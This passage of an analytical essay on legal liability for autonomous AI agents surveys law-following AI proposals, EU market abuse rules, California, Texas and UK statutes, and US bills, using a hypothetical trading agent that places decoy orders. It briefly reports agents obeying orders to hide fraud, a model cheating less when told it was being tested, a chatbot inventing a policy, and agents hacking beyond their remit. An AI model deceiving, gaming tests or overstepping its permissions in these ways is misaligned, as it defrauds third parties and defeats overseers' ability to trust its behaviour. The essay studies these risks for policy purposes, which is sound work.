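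Those criminals intended the extortion, so the example has no intent gap. The gap matters more for a customer who would never order a crime but would not mind the agent cutting a few corners. O'Keefe and colleagues expect many such customers, because "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". They acknowledge that most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone.

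Developers have reasons not to serve this demand. They sell the same model to many customers, and a scandal involving one customer could drive others away. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But most of the models in the test about covering up fraud and violence often obeyed, so a customer looking for an obedient model would have had a choice.

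### Law-Following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users order or reward it. Besides putting legal duties on the agents themselves, the law would impose duties on people, for which they offer four sample rules:

| Who | Sample duty |
|---|---|
| Developer | Take reasonable care that the agent follows the law |
| Anyone who possesses an agent | Do not knowingly possess one that does not follow the law, with some exceptions |
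| Deployer | Strict liability if the agent does not follow the law |
| User | Liability for knowingly using an agent that does not follow the law |

The rules for possessors and users would bring back the incentive to stay ignorant, because someone who never checks whether an agent follows the law does not knowingly possess or use a henchman. The rule for deployers avoids this problem. The rule for developers mostly avoids it, because a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked.

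O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that AI agents obey every law perfectly. They are most confident in their proposal for agents in government, which would have to pass a test before deployment because officials' legal immunities make later lawsuits a weak deterrent. They are unsure how much to demand of private companies. One possibility is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

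An agent that must obey the law against spoofing still needs a definition of when it intends to cancel an order. O'Keefe and colleagues think several approaches could work and do not choose one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) agrees that *mens rea* does not transfer easily to AI. It adds that laws written for people may miss conduct that is harmless when a person does it but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale.

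More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record several objections:

- Treating agents as legal actors might draw attention away from the developers who made them.
- Deciding fairly whether an agent broke the law might require giving it rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal.
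- People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.
- Ordinary liability, adapted from the rules for employers and companies, might be enough for private firms.

Others at the workshop doubted the last point because insurers often pay the damages. Liability then makes companies safer only if insurers can price the risk or help reduce it, and in cybersecurity they do not seem to have managed this.

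Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds it legally workable to give AI systems duties without making them legal persons, since Spanish law already lets investment funds bear duties and pay fines on that basis. But Hernandez Delgado sees no technical reason why training a model to follow the law would be easier than training it to follow moral values, though O'Keefe and colleagues present the law as the clearer and more legitimate target. A model that follows only the letter of the law may exploit loopholes. Following the spirit of the law requires moral and social judgment, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

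Hernandez Delgado's most serious concern is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it afterward. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on a coding task when told it was in a test, which shows that this risk is realistic. A company whose agent committed fraud could then cite the agent's good test score in court. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants monitoring to continue after deployment.

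### Pressures in the other direction

Companies face other risks besides prosecution for an intentional crime, and several of them favor careful design. A company accused of recklessness can use its safety records in its defense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers could argue they were not reckless because they followed voluntary ethics guides and professional advice. A developer might also blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. It would then have to identify the user and possibly show that the safeguards were good enough, which would be difficult without logs and test results.

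*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that openness reduces legal risk for responsible developers. It cites a 1932 case about tugboats in which the court judged negligence by what was reasonable rather than by what was common in the industry. Companies that publicly commit to safety standards strengthen the argument that those standards are reasonable. That could help a developer that keeps its commitments, but it also gives other developers a reason not to make any.

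Civil suits can succeed without proof of intent, but they have been a fairly weak threat to software companies. According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), American courts have usually not applied conventional liability rules to standalone software. Makers of self-driving systems escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash.

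Customers can react faster than courts. Haykel describes how, in April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many programmers cancelled, and the chief executive apologized, paid refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. The customers didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. This pressure works best when the victims are customers who can discover the problem. Spoofing harms other traders, who may never learn which firm misled them, while the firm's own clients may be pleased with its returns.

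The doctrine of wilful blindness limits how much a firm can benefit from ignorance, but only in the clearest cases, and a firm that never kept logs would probably escape it. Regulators can close some of that gap by requiring firms to keep records. Such duties affect what companies write down after a cyberattack.

### How companies have responded to liability

The best evidence that liability changes record-keeping comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to data breaches. A company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators, partly in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court.

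None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the client's security had been good.

Several lawyers had changed their practice after a 2020 ruling that Capital One could not keep an incident report confidential. One said that he had previously obtained written reports about 75% of the time, and now went without them at least that often. This is fairly direct evidence that the ruling changed what lawyers do, though it relies on their own accounts. *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Schneier) describes a related study, based on 69 expert interviews, that also found lawyers discouraging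 formal reports and written advice on repairs. The pressure to avoid written reports has probably continued, since *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes lawyers' advice to assume that privilege will not protect communications with investigators.

These practices can make companies less safe. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff struggled to get money for better security without a written recommendation, and that lawyers made mistakes when passing on advice. Several lawyers also tried to prevent unflattering security reviews before any breach. Record-keeping duties partly countered this, because lawyers were more likely to request a report for clients under close regulatory scrutiny. But one lawyer met European privacy rules and American health-data rules by preparing a separate document.

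Breach cases often concern carelessness, so this evidence complicates the claim about intent. The lawyers feared that a written recommendation would prove negligence if the client had ignored it. In the trading example, a negligence standard gave the firm a reason to keep logs, because they would probably show that it had been careful. A firm that expects its logs to show ignored warnings has a reason not to keep them. Replacing intent with negligence would therefore encourage better safeguards, but not necessarily honest records of failures.

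Allegations against Meta are closer to the intent problem. A federal children's privacy law applies to many general services only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes a letter according to which Meta's legal staff reportedly refused some studies of harm to young people in virtual reality, partly to avoid such knowledge. heise online's *VR risks for children* reports a related allegation that lawyers told researchers not to collect data that could prove children were using the headsets.

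Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that after a whistleblower's disclosures in 2021, lawyers reviewed and edited almost every research report he published there. Meta rejects the allegations. Savage (2025), another former researcher, quotes Meta as saying that lawyers have long worked with research teams and that advising them on privilege is not controversial. She replies that the lawyers also prevented some studies and edited others to obscure the findings. If the allegations are true, Meta avoided research because the results would have given it knowledge. If managers already believed that many users were children, this would also resemble wilful blindness.

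Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996 at least 18 states had given companies some form of privilege for environmental audits. They thought these laws still gave companies poor incentives to look for and report violations. Schwarcz and colleagues would instead keep the investigation of a breach confidential but require companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the breach.

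There is little direct evidence about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is "no reason to think AI will be immune" to the burying of findings, but its evidence comes from cyber insurance, not from an AI company's conduct. Nobody seems to have documented a company that removed an AI agent's logs, cancelled a safety test or chose a less transparent model to avoid liability. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion is at least one prominent example of openness, and LASST then used the report in its lawsuit. How much OpenAI and its competitors publish about the next intrusion will be better evidence of how liability affects them than any comparison with data breaches.

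## Statutes and proposals that change or drop the intent requirement

Legislators could make the futures firm liable for its agent's decoy orders without proof that any person meant to cancel them. European regulators already have a rule of this kind, and politicians in Washington have proposed others since the Hugging Face intrusion. Only some of these laws and proposals remove the intent requirement.

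### Judging an order by its effect

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) prohibits market manipulation, which includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. The definition expressly covers algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. A regulator has to show that an order gave or was likely to give such a signal, but does not have to prove that anyone intended it to.

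If the futures firm traded in Frankfurt, its agent's orders to buy 2,000 contracts would probably break this rule, because they made demand look much higher than it was. The firm could not defend itself by showing that nobody there knew about the strategy. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover, and regulators can also take back the profit.

Criminal punishment still depends on intent. A companion directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU and makes the same distinction. Its financial regulator can fine a firm for misleading orders even if nobody intended to mislead, but the offense in the Financial Services Act 2012 requires intent to create the misleading impression. The Court of Appeal had taken a similar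 view of an older statute in *Winterflood Securities v FSA* (2010), when it rejected the argument of a market-maker facing a £4 million fine that the regulator had to prove a manipulative purpose.

A rule based on an order's effects can catch honest traders. A market-maker's software may post a large bid and withdraw it a moment later because news has arrived, misleading anyone who relied on it. The regulation excuses an order only if the firm had legitimate reasons for it and also followed a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted few such practices, so the market-maker would have to argue that its bid was not misleading because it was willing to trade when it posted the bid. This argument depends on the bid's purpose, so purpose remains useful as evidence even where nobody has to prove it. The regulator can look for that purpose in the pattern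 of orders and need not show what any person intended.

EU law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, keep controls that prevent breaches of the Market Abuse Regulation, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. A firm that bought the profit-only agent and never tested it could be in breach before the agent placed any decoy orders.

American scholars have criticized US law's reliance on scienter. Gina-Gail Fletcher, in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), argues that it weakens deterrence, because an algorithm cannot legally have scienter and the intent of the person behind it is very hard to prove except in the worst cases. She warns that this gives wrongdoers a reason to use algorithms, and she doubts that transparency alone would be enough. Her doubt applies to the trading agent, whose records would show only its own strategy. Tom Lin's *The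 New Market Manipulation* (2017) focuses on making markets harder to manipulate and recommends more trustworthy intermediaries, better cybersecurity and simpler investment strategies. These measures might reduce the harm from decoy orders, but they would not determine who is responsible for the orders.

### Shared pricing software in California

California changed its antitrust law in October 2025, and the change is smaller than it looks. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. It prohibits two things:

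- using or distributing such an algorithm under an agreement or conspiracy that restrains trade;
- using or distributing one while coercing somebody else to adopt a price it recommends.

The ban on conspiracies still requires an agreement. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith of the law firm Davis Polk, summarizes the bill as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". Plaintiffs in California now need to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible, whereas in federal court, according to Morgan Lewis (2025), they generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility that competitors acted independently. The lower standard helps plaintiffs reach the stage where they can demand a company's emails and software records, but they must still prove the agreement at trial.

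Morgan Lewis reports that an early version of the bill would have gone further by banning pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but that lawmakers dropped the ban. Under that version, a hotel that fed its private occupancy figures into shared software and priced its rooms using every participant's figures could have broken the law, regardless of what its managers understood.

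As enacted, AB 325 would not cover two hotels whose separately purchased agents find each other through the booking systems and settle on a minimum price. The hotels do not share an algorithm, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the law does not affect a business using its own proprietary pricing tool. If both hotels had bought the same agent, it could count as a common pricing algorithm, but guests who sued would still need evidence of an agreement. The law's ban on coercion is more useful against a vendor that penalizes customers for overriding its prices.

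Mexico's competition authority was considering a negligence approach in May 2026. Under a negligence test, the two hotels could be liable even though their managers had agreed to nothing, because the managers might have failed to take reasonable care over what their agents were doing.

### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents in LASST's civil suit. Its operative text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, provides that "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

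AB 316 removes a defense, but the plaintiff must still prove any state of mind her claim requires. Suppose a trader raised her bid after seeing the agent's decoy orders and sues the futures firm in California for deceit. She has to prove that the firm knew the orders gave a false impression and intended her to rely on it. AB 316 prevents the firm from arguing that the agent acted on its own. But if she has no evidence that anyone at the firm knew or intended anything, her claim fails even without that defense. LASST has the same difficulty in its suit against OpenAI.

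The statute still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's analysis, Senate floor amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defenses and evidence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 should matter more if the trader sues for negligence. The firm could not then avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent was an independent wrongdoer. It would have to argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen decoy orders, and the published experiments on manipulation make the second argument harder.

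Judges will still have to distinguish evidence about human intent from the argument that the AI acted autonomously. A firm accused of deceit will want to show that it told its agent only to make money and that the agent devised the strategy. That is good evidence that no human intended to deceive anyone, but presenting it is very close to making the autonomy argument. Barring the evidence entirely would come near to presuming intent, and nothing in the statute's wording goes that far.

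### Texas makes intent central

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day as AB 316. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm himself, harm others or commit a crime. Its ban on discrimination also requires intent to discriminate, and a worse outcome for a protected group does not by itself prove that intent.

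The Texas act does not cover the trading agent. Neither its developer nor the futures firm intended any crime, and the agent placed the orders itself rather than encouraging a person to commit a crime.

A company can avoid liability under the act if it discovered the violation through its own adversarial testing, or if it substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. These incentives would make sense in a law about carelessness, but they are much weaker here because the act targets deliberate wrongdoing. A company that never meant any harm has little to fear from it, whether or not it tests its systems.

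### Failing to prevent fraud

Since September 2025, large organizations in the UK have faced an offense that does not require any intent on their own part. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant is a large organization, meaning that it meets at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million;
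2. a person associated with it committed one of the listed fraud offenses; and
3. that person intended to benefit the organization or its clients.

The organization has a defense if it proves that it had "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was reasonable to have none. It can be liable even if it did not know about the fraud, and prosecutors do not have to find a guilty senior manager.

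This would cover the firm whose junior trader used an agent to place decoys, as long as prosecutors could charge the decoys under the general offense of fraud by false representation, because the list does not include the specific offense of creating a misleading impression of a market.

When an AI agent acts unprompted, the agent itself cannot be an associated person. An associated person is an employee, agent or subsidiary, or a person who otherwise performs services for the organization. English law counts companies and other bodies as persons, but not software. Even if a court read "person" to include software, the system would have to commit fraud, which requires dishonesty and an intent to gain or to cause a loss. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a device that responds without human involvement, but the Act has no equivalent provision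 for a device that makes the false statement.

The agent's developer could be an associated person if it runs the agent for the futures firm as a service. Somebody at the developer would then have to commit the fraud, so the same gap would exist there.

### An offense based on harm

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, wants legislators to adapt the UK offense to AI. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) would remove the requirement that a person commit fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offense would cover OpenAI's tests. The company would escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe calls this "a negligence offense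 with the onus of persuasion reversed".

He prefers this to Diamantis's proposal to treat AI systems like employees, partly because his offense takes account of a company's safeguards and does not depend on a pattern of conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. His offense also would not require anyone to match software's behavior to the elements of a crime written for people.

The draft has two problems when applied to the trading agent. The futures firm deployed the agent but did not develop it, so only the developer would be liable, although the firm was better placed to watch the orders and kept the profit. Changing "and" to "or" would fix that. The second problem is harder to fix, because an offense based only on harm does not separate wrongful losses from losses in ordinary competition, as fraud and market abuse rules do. An agent that predicts prices better than its competitors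 also costs them money, and pricing agents can cost hotel guests a great deal without anyone breaking the law. Slabe's examples are attacks on hospitals, power grids and banks, where almost any serious harm is wrongful. For markets, a legislature would probably have to define the wrongful conduct too, perhaps by borrowing the EU's test of misleading signals.

The reversed burden also gives companies a reason to keep records. When a company is accused of negligence, it may be better off without a report showing that it ignored warnings, as lawyers in data-breach cases evidently believe. But if it has to prove its own care, it will struggle to do so without logs and test results. It could still produce written procedures that nobody followed, so the value of the defense would depend on whether the court was willing to examine how the safeguards worked.

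Slabe finds American precedents in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. Prosecutors did not have to prove that an officer had taken part in the violation or known of it. Slabe acknowledges that those cases concerned individuals, not companies. The penalties were also small. Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse, was fined $250. A closer precedent is the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, which figured in TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, but because the failure must be wilful, prosecutors still have to prove a state of mind.

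### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). On October 9, a White House task force warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents or a failure to take responsibility. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences, and that few precedents address who pays when an agent causes damage.

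Existing hacking law is a weak basis for this policy. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. The department requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do. He is probably right about recklessness, but knowing that agents sometimes break out is not the same as intending them to enter a particular computer.

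Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1 to amend the hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests, each carrying criminal and civil liability:

- **Operators**, who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
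- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it.

The developer test is close to negligence, since "should have known" requires no actual awareness. Hawley had earlier described a standard that would be harder for prosecutors to meet. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

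The accounts also differ on whose recklessness counts for operators. Prosecutors can prove the user's recklessness as they would in any other case. But if the agent itself must act recklessly, a court would have to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk, and theories of machine intent would become relevant in a criminal trial.

The bill covers only hacking, not spoofing. If Congress copied its tests into the spoofing statute, the company that sold the trading agent could be guilty for skipping a manipulation test that any reasonable developer would have run. The futures firm operating the agent would be safe as long as it did not know what the agent would do. Developers would therefore have a reason to test their agents, but operators would have a reason not to ask about the results. 葉 reports Murphy's view that executives could go to prison, but the case against imprisoning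 a trader who merely failed to test his agent applies equally to executives.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue developers and, according to The Next Web, would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

### Paying for harm without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would reach much the same result through tort law, which governs compensation for private wrongs. In Slabe's summary, Weil argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like other dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals, whose owners pay for any injury the animals cause, however careful the owners were. Weil has also argued for punitive damages when an accident that did limited harm could easily have been a catastrophe, because no court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer. He told Bloomberg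 that when an agent does what would be a crime for a human, "no one could be liable under current law". That fairly describes many criminal cases, but it is too sweeping if it includes civil claims, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

His proposal fits a hacked hospital better than a manipulated market, because American courts have traditionally imposed strict liability for dangerous activities only where they cause physical harm, and traders who buy at a false price lose only money. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified to the Senate in September, made a similar distinction. LaCasse (2026), in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected with AI cyber incidents. For other losses from attacks by agents, he proposed letting victims sue under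 the hacking law.

### Over-deterrence and unfairness

| Rule or proposal | Who is liable | What must be proved | Effect on safety effort | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Abuse Regulation (fines) | Whoever places the order, usually a firm | An actual or likely misleading signal | Strong reason to prevent manipulation | Can catch honest orders |
| AB 325 | Users and sellers of shared pricing software | An agreement, or coercion | Little for a firm with its own agent | Misses coordination without agreement |
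| AB 316 | Nobody new | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Some, mainly in negligence claims | Does not supply intent |
| Texas act | Developers and deployers | Intent to bring about a listed harm | Credits testing, but few careless firms need the credit | Misses unprompted harm |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Large organizations | Fraud by an associated person; the firm may prove reasonable procedures | Strong, but for controls on people | An AI system is not a person |
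| Slabe's offense | Companies that develop and deploy the system | Serious harm; the firm may prove due care | Strong, including for keeping records | No filter for lawful losses |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators; poor safeguards and "should have known" for developers | Strong for developers, weak for operators who avoid finding out | Prison for carelessness |
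| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm from the AI system | Strong for prevention | Careful developers pay too |
| Weil's strict liability | Developers | Harm from the AI system | Strong for prevention, weaker for monitoring | Over-deterrence; poor fit for financial losses |

Slabe objects that strict criminal liability could over-deter, meaning that it could discourage activity worth more than the harm the activity causes. He argues that discouraging some transport of nuclear waste does little harm because such transport serves one purpose, whereas AI has many beneficial uses.

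Whether strict liability for damages leads developers to withdraw useful agents depends largely on what they can charge. Suppose an agent earns its developer $2 million a year in fees, gives customers $10 million in value beyond what they pay, and causes $5 million of harm to outsiders, for a net gain to society of $7 million. A developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $3 million and might withdraw the agent. If it raised its fees by $4 million, it would make $1 million and its customers would still be $6 million better off. The risk of withdrawal is greatest where developers cannot raise fees, as with models they give away, or where courts award far more than the harm.

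Another objection is that punishment without fault is unfair, and setting the penalty more accurately does not answer it. For a careful firm, paying damages is a cost of business, but a criminal conviction publicly marks it as a wrongdoer. Slabe argues that convicting companies that were ready to prove their care would weaken the condemnation a conviction should express. His due diligence defense protects most of these companies, though a small one that took sensible precautions but kept few records might still fail to prove its care.

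Taking back the profit is much easier to justify. If the futures firm earned $4 million because its agent misled other traders, the firm can be required to give up the money without any judgment of anyone's character. If regulators caught every case, this would also remove nearly half of the profit-only agent's advantage in the earlier example.
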